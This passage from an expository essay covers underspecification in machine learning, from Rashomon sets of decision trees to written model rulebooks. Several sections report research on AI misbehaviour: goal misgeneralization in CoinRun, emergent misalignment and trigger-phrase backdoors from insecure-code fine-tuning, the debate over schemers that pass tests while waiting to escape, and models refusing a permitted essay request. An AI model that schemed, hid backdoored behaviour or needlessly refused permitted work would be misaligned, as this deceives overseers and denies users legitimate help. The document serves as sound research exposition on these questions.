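Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, avoided this by ruling out large groups of trees at once. They score a tree by its error rate plus a fixed penalty for each leaf, so lower is better. Suppose the best score is 0.20, the Rashomon set includes scores up to 0.22, and the penalty is 0.01 per leaf. If a partly built tree has eight leaves and its finished part already adds 0.15 in errors, every way of completing it will score at least 0.23, so the search can skip them all.

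On one small dataset, this method found about 100 million near-best trees in 46 seconds. In the same time, a standard method for sampling trees found 488 different ones, and others that trained trees on random parts of the data found around 20,000. Most of the trees from these methods weren't good enough to be in the Rashomon set. Xin and colleagues point out that they needed a complete list for comparison to know how little sampling finds.

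A complete list also supports claims about every near-best tree. For example, in data on who would accept a coupon for a bar, the most important variable in every near-best tree was how often people already went to bars. A sample could establish this only for the trees it included.

As with programs, different decision trees can behave the same way. For example, a tree that predicts "yes" when two conditions hold can check either condition first. In *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025) reduced each tree to a standard logical formula so that trees with the same behavior would match.

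| Dataset | Near-best trees | Different behaviors |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 12,785 | 2,135 |
| Coupons | 666 | 55 |
| Wine quality | 6,936 | 1,409 |
| Breast cancer | 24,052 | 4,657 |

These are averages over repeated samples of the data. The number of trees was between 5 and 12 times the number of behaviors.

The list can also be too short, because it includes only trees built from the questions a researcher allowed. Earlier methods needed yes/no features, so a researcher might turn age into "under 25?" and "under 45?" and miss any good tree that splits at 31. *ArborEnum* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that can consider every possible cutoff. As the researchers added cutoffs, they found more near-best trees and more people with conflicting predictions. The important features usually appeared early, but it took more cutoffs for the number of conflicts to level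 off.

### What retraining misses

Nobody can list the full Rashomon set of a large neural network, so researchers usually retrain the network several times and compare the results. If all the retrained models meet the tolerance, they are a sample from the Rashomon set. Ambiguity and discrepancy measured on this sample can't be higher than on the full set, but can be much lower. For this reason, D'Amour and colleagues call variation between seeds a "conservative indicator" of underspecification.

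The shortfall can be large. Marx and colleagues fitted 1,100 linear models to COMPAS with a standard tool, varying the penalties on large weights instead of the seed. These models had an ambiguity of 10% and a discrepancy of 7%, compared with the exact figures of 44% and 17%. For decision trees, however, Frohnapfel and colleagues found that plain retraining came close to the full set's ambiguity. The shortfall therefore depends on the kind of model and on what the researchers vary between runs, and measuring it requires a more thorough search.

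Changing the *optimizer*, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training, can reveal differences that new seeds don't. In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) trained networks to forecast how much US stock prices would fluctuate the next day. They combined four network designs with three optimizers and tested the networks on 564,795 new observations. In 59 of the 66 pairwise comparisons between the 12 combinations, they found no statistically significant difference in average error. The errors were similar, though this result doesn't prove they were equal.

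To separate the optimizer's effect from chance, the researchers then gave each optimizer the same starting weights and the same order of examples. In 11 of 12 comparisons, changing the optimizer changed the predictions 1.3 to 7.8 times as much as rerunning either optimizer with a new seed. The predictions differed by 5% to 17% of the typical forecast error, while the sizes of the errors differed by less than 0.7%. This could matter to an investor, because when the researchers used the forecasts to choose stocks, portfolios with similar returns for their risk differed by up to 58% in the amount of trading.

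A more direct approach is to train a model to be unlike the ones already found. Chak and Anderson (2026) did this with genetic data from breast cancer patients in *Finding Multiple Interpretations in Datasets*. They trained ten ordinary models and listed the 25 most important genes in each. They then trained three more models one after another, penalizing each for relying on genes that were important in a separate ordinary model or in any earlier model in this series.

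| | Ten ordinary models | Three models trained to differ |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new patients | 77.5% to 83.6% | 78.2% to 82.2% |
| Different genes across all the top-25 lists | 65 | 75 |
| Genes on every list | 9 | 0 |

The three new lists shared no genes with each other, but the paper's results show that 26 of their 75 genes were on at least one of the ordinary models' lists. The paper's conclusion nonetheless describes the new lists as entirely separate from the ordinary ones. The other 49 genes were new, so the ten ordinary runs had missed many genes that a good model could rely on. The third model is weaker evidence than the other two because it did very badly on a part of the training objective meant to keep the number of important genes small.

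Chak and Anderson didn't compare the models' predictions, and models that use different genes may still make the same ones. If two genes are usually active together, a model can use either one and reach the same answer for nearly every patient. The choice would matter for patients in whom the two genes aren't active together. They suggest repeating the search until performance drops, since a pipeline that keeps producing good but dissimilar models is probably underspecified.

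### The coin at the end of the level

All these methods compare models with one another, so they can miss a gap if every model fills it the same way. Langosco, Koch and others gave a well-known example in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained an agent to play CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When they moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles skillfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

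An agent shows *goal misgeneralization* when it keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for something other than the intended goal. If the coin is always at the end of the level, "go to the coin" and "go to the end" earn the same reward, so training on more such levels or testing on held-out ones can't distinguish the two goals. If every seed produces an agent that runs to the end, the agents will agree with each other even on levels where the coin is elsewhere.

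The agent missed the coin much less often when the researchers put it in a random place in just 2% of the training levels. In a set of 100,000 levels, 2% would be 2,000 levels in which the two rules can lead to different rewards.

A single level of this kind rules out "go to the end" if the specification requires the agent to get the coin every time. Training is less strict, because an agent that always runs to the end still earns at least 98% of the possible reward when the coin is there in 98% of levels. With a 5% tolerance, that agent would remain in the Rashomon set. A rare case therefore needs either enough weight in training or a separate test.

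Moving the coin resolves this ambiguity but not others, such as whether the coin's color or its shape matters. In another of the researchers' experiments, an agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze. When it later had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it usually went to the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents on a simpler version of this task and found that changing only the random seed could change which object an agent preferred.

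### Fine-tuning on one task

Language models raise the same problem on a larger scale, because developers often *fine-tune* them (train them further) on a narrow task and then use them for many others. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and others fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples. In each example, a user asked for help with code and received an answer containing an undisclosed security flaw.

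The fine-tuned model's answers about ethics and politics changed too, although the examples had nothing to do with either. On eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. Some said that AI should enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions. The researchers had selected the eight questions, and the rate was lower on a broader set.

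Two controls helped isolate the cause of the change. A model trained on secure code didn't become misaligned, so fine-tuning on code wasn't enough to produce the effect. Another model was trained on the same insecure code, but the users in its training data said they needed it for a computer security class. That model didn't give misaligned answers to the eight questions either, so insecure code wasn't enough by itself. The effect depended on whether the user had asked for insecure code.

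The 6,000 examples specified how to answer requests for code and left every other kind of answer open. A developer who tested the fine-tuned model only on similar coding requests would not have noticed the change. Even a broader test could miss such a change. In another experiment, the researchers trained models to write insecure code only when the user's message contained a particular trigger phrase. About half of these models' answers to the eight questions were misaligned when the phrase was present, compared with less than 0.1% when it was absent.

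## Does the number of compliant models predict which one training produces?

Many possible models fit the insecure-code examples, and training produced one that gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Developers want to predict which compliant model they will get, and one way to guess is to ask which kind is most numerous. This reasoning is best known from a debate about *scheming*.

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith 2023) uses "schemer" for an AI that performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. A schemer has to understand how its developers are training it and care about something beyond its current task. It also behaves well on tests designed to reveal its motives, so testing may not expose it.

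### The counting argument

Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins. Carlsmith considers four kinds of model that could earn a high reward:

- a model that wants gold coins, as the developers intended;
- a model that wants something that nearly always comes with gold coins;
- a model that wants the reward itself;
- a schemer, which wants something else in the long run, such as paperclips or staples, and collects coins because doing well in training will help it get power.

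A model that isn't scheming needs a goal closely tied to coins or reward, but a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, so there are "more" schemers that do well in training. The *strict counting argument* is that training will therefore probably produce a schemer, other things equal.

Carlsmith sets out this argument but doubts the last step, which assumes that training is about equally likely to select each individual model. If we call that probability the model's weight, the odds of getting a schemer are

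(number of schemers / number of non-schemers) × (average weight of a schemer / average weight of a non-schemer).

The strict argument estimates the first ratio and assumes that the second is 1. To show how much that assumption could matter, Carlsmith imagines 2^100 schemer-like goals for every goal that isn't schemer-like. If each training step can halve the set of remaining goals, 100 steps are enough to cancel that advantage, and a large training run may have more than a million. In the formula, if the average weight of schemers were 2^110 times smaller than that of non-schemers, the odds of a schemer would be 1 to 1,024. Similarly, factories reliably build cars even though almost no arrangement of car parts is a car.

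Carlsmith gives more weight to a *hazy counting argument*. A model could be a schemer and still earn a high reward in many ways, so we should take the possibility seriously unless we have a good reason to think that training selects against schemers. Similarly, suppose Bob ate out in a town with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. He may prefer Mexican food, so the odds that he had Chinese food aren't simply 10 to 1, but the number of restaurants still seems somewhat relevant. Carlsmith admits that this version is informal and would like someone to separate it into clearer parts.

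Carlsmith puts the overall probability that training produces a schemer at about 25%. This assumes standard training methods, varied long tasks from the real world, and a model that is somewhat better than humans, pursues goals coherently and understands its situation. The estimate draws on the count, but also on whether scheming would be a good way to gain power and on how training changes a model in small steps. If schemer-like goals are common, for example, one of them may be close to whatever goal the model already has.

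### The same argument for overfitting

A model *overfits* if it does well on its training data but badly on new data. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, point out that a counting argument would lead us to expect overfitting nearly every time, because a model that generalizes has to answer new questions correctly, while an overfitted model can give almost any answers.

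Their example is a network that learned to add pairs of numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums. The training data fixed the answers to 992 pairs, which leaves about 10^430,096,561 functions that fit. Networks trained on this problem generalize to new pairs. If training instead picked uniformly at random from those functions, it would get each new sum right with probability 1/19,999, and its chance of getting more than half of them right would be roughly 1 in 10^185,000,000.

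Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues showing that networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new data, so limits on what networks can represent don't explain why they generalize. The researchers added a term to the training objective that rewarded a network for doing badly on a separate set of data. The resulting networks were almost perfect on the training data and no better than chance on new data. Ordinary training avoided these networks, even though their weights were often close to those of a normally trained network that got 98.5% of new cases right.

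Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the *principle of indifference*, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when we have no reason to favor one. The principle works for dice because people make dice to land evenly. But its results, like those of any count, depend on how we list the possibilities. If we list them as "six" and "not six", the principle gives a six a probability of 1/2.

Some philosophers keep a restricted version of the principle. Michael Huemer, for example, would apply it only to whatever is most fundamental in explaining the outcome. On that view, one could spread probability evenly over an AI's possible goals if the goal were a separate component that drove everything the AI did. Belrose and Pope doubt that networks have such a component. They think training produces many situation-dependent habits, some of which people then describe as a goal.

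Carlsmith answered that people also have explicit goals that explain what they do. Someone who buys a plane ticket to New York usually does so because they want to go there. If an AI plans in a similar way, its goals could help explain its behavior even if they aren't stored in one place.

Carlsmith also defended the hazy argument against the comparison with overfitting. Suppose Bob went golfing last week, although his town has ten cinemas for every golf course. We learn that we can't predict Bob's leisure activities by counting, but we learn little about what food he likes. Similarly, we may learn little about which goals training favors from the fact that it avoids overfitting.

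The comparison still damages the strict argument, because equal weights give a prediction here that is wrong by an enormous margin. How much it damages the hazy argument depends on why training avoids overfitting. If the reason also applies to schemers, the comparison is evidence against scheming. But it wouldn't be if training simply favored models that do well on new tests, because schemers do well on those tests too.

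Belrose and Pope suggest that training might disfavor schemers because networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, whereas a schemer has to change its behavior sharply when it notices a real chance to escape. They also think that scheming needs long chains of reasoning that would be hard for networks to learn. They put the probability that scheming emerges by itself at perhaps 0.1% or less. That estimate depends on these claims about training being right, because refuting an argument for a high probability doesn't by itself make the probability low.

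### What should one count?

The number of functions is a poor guide partly because many settings of a network's weights can produce the same function. In the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, Evan Hubinger, Steven Byrnes and others replied that a proper counting argument must account for this. Simple functions can be implemented in more ways because they leave more of a network or program free to vary.

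For example, suppose every program is a file of exactly 100 bits, and the computer ignores any bits after the end of the program. A general rule for addition takes 20 bits, so the other 80 can be anything and 2^80 files contain the rule. A program that memorizes the training answers takes 70 bits, and the remaining 30 determine how it answers every other question. This gives 2^30 memorizing files, or about a billion, and each computes a different function, while the rule is a single function. But the files containing the rule outnumber all the memorizing files together by 2^50 to one, so if training is equally likely to pick any file, it will almost certainly find the rule.

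Byrnes thinks that counting this way still supports the worry about scheming, because a schemer can take whatever is in the unused bits as its goal. To see what this depends on, suppose a capable model takes 40 of 100 bits before it has a goal. The intended goal takes some of the remaining 60. A schemer instead uses some of them for code to work out that it should behave well for now, and any bits left over become its goal.

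| Bits for the intended goal | Extra bits for scheming | Files with the intended model | Files with a schemer | More common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 2^30 | 2^50 | Schemers, by about a million to one |
| 30 | 40 | 2^30 | 2^20 | Intended model, by 1,024 to one |
| 5 | 10 | 2^55 | 2^50 | Intended model, by 32 to one |

These numbers are invented, but the two sides disagree about which row is closest to the truth. Byrnes argues that a very capable AI would already be able to plan and deceive, so scheming would need little extra code. Carlsmith points out that both schemers and non-schemers would need detailed concepts of honesty and human values. If a model already has these concepts, making one of them its goal might take only a few bits, as in the last row.

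Speed matters as well as size. A schemer has to spend time working out how its long-term goal bears on each task and checking for chances to escape. Carlsmith guesses that the resulting drop in performance outweighs any advantage schemers get from simpler goals. Developers might be able to make the drop larger, for example by giving the model less time to think.

Another commenter asked what counting the possibilities still adds once each one has a weight. Suppose a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 throws. Almost every possible value for its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that the true value is close to 60%. The commenter also mentioned the CoinRun agent. A huge number of strange rules would have fit the levels with a moved coin, but training on those levels still made the agent miss the coin much less often.

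Others in the discussion replied that models that generalize in unwanted ways still greatly outnumber the rest under any plausible weighting. Settling this would require measuring the weights. Nobody has done so for schemers, but researchers have measured something similar for overfitting.

### The volume hypothesis

A neural network's weights are usually continuous numbers, so one can't count their possible settings. One can instead measure a group of networks by its volume, the share of the parameter space it occupies under some probability distribution. According to the *volume hypothesis*, among the networks that fit the training data, those that do well on new data occupy much more volume than those that do badly. Training would then generalize well mainly because it is more likely to land in a larger region. The main alternative is that the training method is biased toward networks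 that do well on new data, even if they occupy little volume.

For the perceptron in the alarm example, "never ring" takes up 1/8 of the volume, while the three behaviors that ring in exactly one case together take up another 1/8. Mingard and colleagues also prove that adding layers to a very wide network strengthens this bias toward behaviors that give nearly the same answer in every case. Weighting the behaviors equally is therefore wrong even before training begins.

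*Guess and check* can test the hypothesis on larger networks. It draws every weight at random, keeps the network only if it gets all the training examples right, and repeats. The kept networks are a fair sample of the volume that fits the examples, because no training method has influenced them. If they do as well on new data as trained networks, volume alone can explain generalization.

Chiang and others did this and concluded that random networks generalized about as well as trained ones. Peleg and Hein (2024) repeated the comparison in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* and found that the result depended on the trained networks' starting weights. The task was to tell zeros from sevens, using 16 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For each method, they collected 2,000 networks that classified all 16 images correctly. With the starting weights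 that Chiang and others had used, networks trained by stochastic gradient descent averaged 83.6% on new images, and random ones averaged 82.8%. With better starting weights, the trained networks reached 96.3%.

The original starting weights were so large that they made a network's outputs extreme. Once the network classified the training examples correctly, the error signal nearly vanished and training almost stopped. Random networks don't have this problem, because multiplying all the weights in a layer by the same positive number doesn't change which digit the network chooses.

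Peleg and Hein also made the networks wider, which helped the trained ones but had little effect on the random ones. Making them deeper hurt both. They conclude that the benefit of width comes from the training method, while the harm from depth comes from the network's design. In this experiment, training consistently produced networks from only a small part of the volume that fits.

Other researchers found the opposite. Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, measured volumes for a small network that learned to classify points on spirals. Among the networks that fit the training data, those in the largest regions classified new points very well. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *High entropy advantage in neural networks generalizability*, extended this result to several other tasks. Typical networks from the large regions generally did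 better than networks found by stochastic gradient descent, especially when the networks were narrow.

### Counting networks at each level of accuracy

Guess and check works only with very little data. A function that answers at random has a 1 in 65,536 chance of getting all 16 yes/no examples right, and a 1 in 10^30 chance of getting all 30 examples right if each has ten possible answers. Real networks have somewhat different odds, but the method still soon becomes impractical as examples are added.

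Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, used a method from physics to study larger datasets. They restricted every weight to −1 or 1, which made the number of possible networks finite. Their base model has 75,958 weights and therefore 2^75,958 possible settings. For each level of test accuracy, they wanted to know how many settings reach that level and also get every training example right. Physicists call such a count a *density of states*.

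The Wang–Landau method estimates it with a random walk. It keeps a running total for each combination of training score and test score, starting from zero, and repeats these steps:

1. Flip a few of the network's weights and work out its new scores.
2. If the total for the new scores is no higher than the total for the old ones, accept the change. If it is higher by d, accept with probability e^(−d), and otherwise return to the old weights.
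3. Add a fixed amount, initially 1, to the total for the network's current scores.
4. When the walk has visited all the combinations about equally often, halve the amount added in step 3 and carry on.

The method stops when the amount is tiny. By then, the totals are close to the logarithms of the counts, apart from a constant.

To see why, suppose 1,000 networks score 30% on the test and one scores 90%, and each step proposes one of them at random. At first, the walk spends nearly all its time among the networks that score 30%, so their total rises quickly. As it rises, the walk accepts a smaller share of the proposals to return to them. It divides its time equally between the two scores only when the total for 30% exceeds the total for 90% by ln 1,000, or about 6.9, because it then accepts only one in 1,000 proposals to go back. The difference between the totals therefore shows that there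 are 1,000 times as many networks at 30% as at 90%.

Even so, the calculations took 304 hours on several graphics processors for the base model with 600 MNIST images, and 645 hours for the widest model. To save time, Pakman and colleagues looked only at networks that got at most five training images wrong and only at a range of test accuracies around the most common one.

The table gives their results for the base model on MNIST, now with all ten digits. "Typical" is the most common test accuracy among networks that fit the training data. The number of such networks falls so fast above and below this accuracy that one picked at random would almost always score close to it.

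| Training images | Typical network that fits | Trained by gradient descent on all images at once | Trained by gradient descent in small batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |

With 30 images, gradient descent on all the images at once beat the typical network by 30.2 percentage points. With 600, its lead was 13.5 points. The pattern was similar for a deeper model, a wider model and a second collection of images, though the lead didn't shrink with every increase in the number of images. For the deeper model on MNIST, it fell from 25.7 points to 8.3, then rose to 12.6.

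Pakman and colleagues think this explains the earlier disagreement. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 training examples, where networks that fit can differ greatly and the training method matters a lot. Yang and colleagues used much more data, so most of the networks that fit generalize well. Pakman and colleagues' experiments fall in between, and most of their results move in the expected direction.

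The explanation is plausible, but the gap remains with 600 images. The lead also looks different if we compare errors. The typical network makes 1.7 times as many errors as one trained on all the images at once when there are 30 images, and 2.2 times as many when there are 600. Compared with a network trained in small batches, the ratio falls from 1.6 with 30 images to 1.4 with 600. Whether the training method matters less as data increases therefore depends on the method and on how we measure its advantage.

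The studies differed in more than the amount of data. Pakman and colleagues' networks had only two possible values for each weight, while most networks use continuous weights. Their wider networks did better even when drawn at random, which Peleg and Hein hadn't found. The advantage Yang and colleagues found for typical networks disappeared in one task once the network was wide enough.

Pakman and colleagues add that large volume doesn't explain good generalization by itself, because volume doesn't depend on what the right answers are and generalization does. They think networks generalize well because they are biased toward simple functions, which helps when the right answers also follow simple patterns. If so, the volume hypothesis would be evidence against training producing schemers only if scheming were complicated for a network to do.

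### The volume around one network

A language model has far too many weights for these methods. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) instead measure the region around a single trained network. They start from its weights and move outward in a straight line until the network's behavior has changed by more than a set amount. The network's neighborhood is the region within these limits in all directions, and its *local volume* is the probability that randomly drawn starting weights would land there.

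Their example is Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million parameters. They allowed its predictions to change by an average of 0.01 nats of KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The chance of landing in this neighborhood is about

1 in 10^(3.6 × 10^8),

which is a 1 followed by 360 million zeros. Expressed in bits, this is 3.6 × 10^8 × log2 10, or about 1.2 billion. It would be as likely for a fair coin to land heads 1.2 billion times in a row.

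The estimate is uncertain because there are so many dimensions. One can estimate a volume by choosing random directions, measuring how far the region extends in each, and raising those distances to the power of the number of dimensions. With 31 million dimensions, a direction in which the region extends 1% further counts about 10^134,000 times as much. A few long directions can make up nearly all the volume, and a random sample will almost certainly miss them. Scherlis and Belrose reduce this problem by sampling more often in directions where the network's behavior seems to change slowly. Their method is still much more likely to underestimate the volume than overestimate it, so the true probability may be higher.

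This also covers only the neighborhood of one network, not the whole compliant set. Networks far away in parameter space can behave identically. For example, a layer's 1,000 interchangeable units can be rearranged in about 10^2,568 ways without changing what the network does. Others fit the training data equally well but behave differently on other inputs. The 1.2 billion bits therefore don't measure how much the training data left undetermined, or how likely training was to produce a model like Pythia.

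Local volume is more useful for comparing networks. Scherlis and Belrose found that overfitted networks had smaller neighborhoods than networks that generalized well, which is consistent with the volume hypothesis. In principle, one could compare a schemer with an honest model in the same way, but the estimates would have to be very accurate. An error of 1% in 1.2 billion bits is 12 million bits, far more than the 100 bits in Carlsmith's example. Some of the error might cancel if both estimates were wrong in the same direction, but one would still have to find all the other neighborhoods of schemers and honest models and add up the volumes for each.

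Even a complete set of volumes would give the probabilities only if training produced networks in proportion to their volume. Scherlis and Belrose think this is probably false for real networks. They find it more reasonable that volume determines how likely training is to end up in each large region of the parameter space, but not where it ends up within that region. They also suggest that popular training methods such as Adam partly cancel the advantage of simple functions. The weights in the formula for the odds of a schemer could therefore change with the optimizer, as trained models' predictions do.

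### Rare cases

Even if nearly all the networks that fit a large dataset also scored well on new data, the one training produced could still behave badly in rare situations. A model that does something harmful on one input in a million would almost always pass a test of 10,000 random inputs, but with a million uses a day, it would do harm about once a day.

Density-of-states estimates have the same limitation. Pakman and colleagues grouped networks whose scores differed by fewer than ten of the 10,000 test images, so a network that fails on a few important images can be in the same group as one that gets them right. A finer grouping would help with ordinary errors but not with a schemer that recognizes tests and answers them correctly. The schemer would have the same score as an honest model with the same answers, so the count for that score would include both.

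## How much do written rules settle for a language model?

Developers can also narrow the choice between compliant models by writing down, in plain language, how a model should behave. OpenAI published the first version of its rulebook, the Model Spec, in 2024. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that some rules are fixed, such as the ban on helping anyone build a bomb, while others are defaults that users and developers can change, such as the usual tone. Short examples illustrate the rules. In one, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write it, and opening with ethical objections is a violation.

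Anthropic calls the rulebook for its Claude models a *constitution*. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes the original training method. A model criticizes and rewrites its own answers according to a randomly chosen principle, then judges which of two answers better fits a principle chosen the same way. Developers train the final model on the results, so the first model's interpretation of the principles affects how the final model behaves.

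A solver can check whether an output satisfies a formal contract, but a rule such as "respect everyone's privacy" needs an *interpreter*, a person or model that decides what the rule requires in a concrete case. Researchers therefore estimate how much a rulebook leaves open by collecting cases and measuring interpreters' disagreement about them.

Disagreement between interpreters reveals only some of what a rule leaves open. "Reply in English or French" allows many different replies, but interpreters would all agree on which ones comply, so their verdicts wouldn't show how many there are. "Reply in a suitable language" might allow the same replies, but interpreters could disagree about which ones comply. Comparing the replies that models write could reveal both the range a rule allows and any ambiguity about what complies, but it would also pick up differences that have nothing to do with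 the rules.

### Twelve models and 300,000 conflicts

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, looked for gaps by making values conflict. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. For each pair, a language model wrote a request that made it hard to serve both values, along with versions in which the user already favored one of them. This produced more than 300,000 varied scenarios. In one, an internet company that serves wealthy cities and poor rural areas must decide whether to charge the poorer customers less. Claude Opus 4 argued for the lower prices, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 stressed profitability.

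To score such differences, Claude Opus 4 wrote a scale of possible answers for each value, from 0 (strongly opposing it) to 6 (strongly favoring it), and placed twelve models' answers on it. The disagreement score is the larger of the two values' standard deviations across the twelve models. Zhang and colleagues treated 1.5 or more as high. If six models score 5 and six score 2, every model is 1.5 from the average, so the scenario just qualifies. If eleven models score 5 and one scores 0, the standard deviation is about 1.4 and the scenario doesn't qualify. When eleven models have the same score, the scenario qualifies only if they score 6 and the other model scores 0, or the reverse.

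At least two models differed significantly in over 220,000 scenarios. In more than 70,000, the divergence was much wider, with some models favoring a value and others opposing it.

To check whether this was related to written rules, Zhang and colleagues examined the five OpenAI models among the twelve. Three models from different companies, each given the whole Model Spec, judged by majority vote whether each response complied. In the table, a response fails if the judges found it non-compliant or couldn't tell.

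| Verdicts on the five responses | Random scenarios | Scenarios with high disagreement among OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| All pass | 76.1% | 17.9% |
| Some pass and some fail | 22.8% | 77.0% |
| All fail | 1.1% | 5.1% |

Joint failures were about five times as common when the models disagreed. In a finer comparison, they rose from 0.7% of scenarios with low disagreement to 9.7% with high disagreement, a more than 13-fold increase. The paper's headline figure of 5 to 13 times refers only to joint failures. Scenarios with at least one failing response became only 3.4 times as common.

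If five very different responses all fail, there may be no response that can pass. For example, some users wanted information that could be dangerous but also had legitimate uses in research. Providing it broke the safety rules, but refusing broke the rule to assume good intentions. A formal contract with this fault would be infeasible, because it would allow no output for a valid input.

When very different responses all pass, the rules don't determine which one a model should give. One user asked how to build tools for self-defense. All five models refused to explain how to make a gun from household items, but some suggested safer ways to stay protected and others offered no alternatives. The judges accepted every response, although some were clearly more useful.

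In 77% of the high-disagreement scenarios (the middle row of the table), the judges accepted some responses and rejected others. On their reading, the Model Spec did distinguish between the responses, and at least one model didn't follow it. This result is harder to reconcile with the idea that disagreement is a sign of gaps in the rules.

Models can also agree with each other and still break a rule. All five models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues count this as a violation, because the Model Spec puts no topic off limits and its tobacco example shows the model helping without moralizing. Someone who gives more weight to the rules on factual accuracy could defend the refusal.

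Differences in training could also explain the disagreement. Seven of the twelve models came from other companies, with their own data, methods and rules, so they might have disagreed with OpenAI's models even if the Model Spec were completely clear. OpenAI's five models also differ from one another in size and training. The experiments with random seeds showed that even copies of one network can behave differently after the same training. In a summary of the work, Zhang and colleagues accept that training data and alignment procedures probably contributed, so gaps in the rules may not be the only cause. They also warn that the values came from Claude's conversations and that Claude models did most of the scoring.

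An experiment could separate these explanations by training copies of one model on two versions of a rulebook that differ only in a single clause, which one version states more clearly. If the clause matters, copies trained on the clearer version should disagree less in the cases the clause covers.

### Different verdicts on the same response

The three judges read the same rules and the same responses, so their disagreements are more direct evidence of unclear wording. On 5,000 responses, two judges agreed 72% of the time on average, but some of this agreement was due to chance. The judges rejected about 40% of the responses. Two judges who rejected responses at random at that rate would agree in 0.4² + 0.6² = 52% of cases. Fleiss' kappa, a standard correction, divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

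(0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.42.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In one disputed case, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model wrote one. OpenAI's o3 accepted the response because nothing in it was false, but Claude Sonnet 4 rejected it because it left out well-established theories. The Model Spec requires factual accuracy, and the judges disagreed about whether an omission can violate that requirement.

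He and colleagues studied such disagreements one rule at a time. They turned 56 principles from Anthropic's constitution into requirements that begin "Your response must", and five openly available models judged whether responses from real chatbot conversations met them. If a share p of the judges say that a response complies, the entropy of their verdicts is

−p log2 p − (1 − p) log2 (1 − p).

This is 0 if all five agree, 0.72 bits if one dissents and 0.97 bits if they split three to two.

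For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the scenarios, and for two of those rules, in over 85%. One requires a response to recognize a right to universal equality and fair treatment, and the other requires it to show a desire solely for humanity's benefit.

These percentages depend heavily on panel size. If each judge independently says "complies" with probability 0.7, two judges disagree 42% of the time, but a panel of five contains at least one dissenter 83% of the time. Marx and colleagues' measure of ambiguity has the same weakness.

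Changing the format may also have created disagreement. Anthropic's original principles were for choosing the better of two responses, so someone comparing two pancake recipes could treat a principle about recognizing universal equality as irrelevant. When the principle becomes a rule that every response must recognize universal equality, it is unclear whether a pancake recipe breaks it.

### Rewriting rules and constraining interpreters

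He and colleagues tried to reduce disagreement by having a language model rewrite five rules. A different model then judged responses using each of 12 strategies adapted from legal interpretation, such as reading a rule narrowly by its words or broadly by its purpose. The table gives shortened versions of the rules and their average entropy on 5,000 conversations that the researchers hadn't used for rewriting.

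| Original: the response must... | Revised: the response must... | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| discourage and oppose torture and cruelty | not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| respect everyone's privacy and property | not infringe upon them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| respect freedom of thought and religion | contain nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| minimize overall threats to humanity | prioritize actions that reduce global risks | 0.413 | 0.033 |
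| minimize long-term risks for humanity | prioritize actions that reduce those risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Most of the seven people who compared the two versions saw no substantial change in meaning. But the first three revisions replace a duty to do something with a duty to avoid something. A pancake recipe doesn't oppose torture, so it arguably breaks the original rule, but it plainly meets the revised one. Much of the disagreement may have disappeared because a response can meet the new rule without addressing the subject at all.

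Low entropy is a poor goal by itself, because a rule that every response satisfies has an entropy of zero, just as any program that finishes satisfies the postcondition "true". One of the two rewriting methods guarded against this by penalizing large edits, but He and colleagues add that neither method guarantees that a rule still does what its author intended. The test used a single model to play all 12 interpreters, so it doesn't show that different models would agree about the new wording.

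In a separate experiment, the researchers kept the wording the same and gave all five judges the same strategy. This usually reduced disagreement on the five most disputed rules, but how much depended on the rule. Many strategies helped with a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, while only a few helped with the one about humanity's benefit.

Allowing fewer strategies can increase entropy, although He and colleagues argue that it can't. If nine of the 12 strategies lead to "complies" and three lead to "violates", the entropy is 0.81 bits. If a rulebook permits only two of these strategies, one from each group, the entropy rises to 1 bit. Restricting interpretation helps only if the remaining strategies tend to lead to the same verdict.

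### Undecided readers and divided readers

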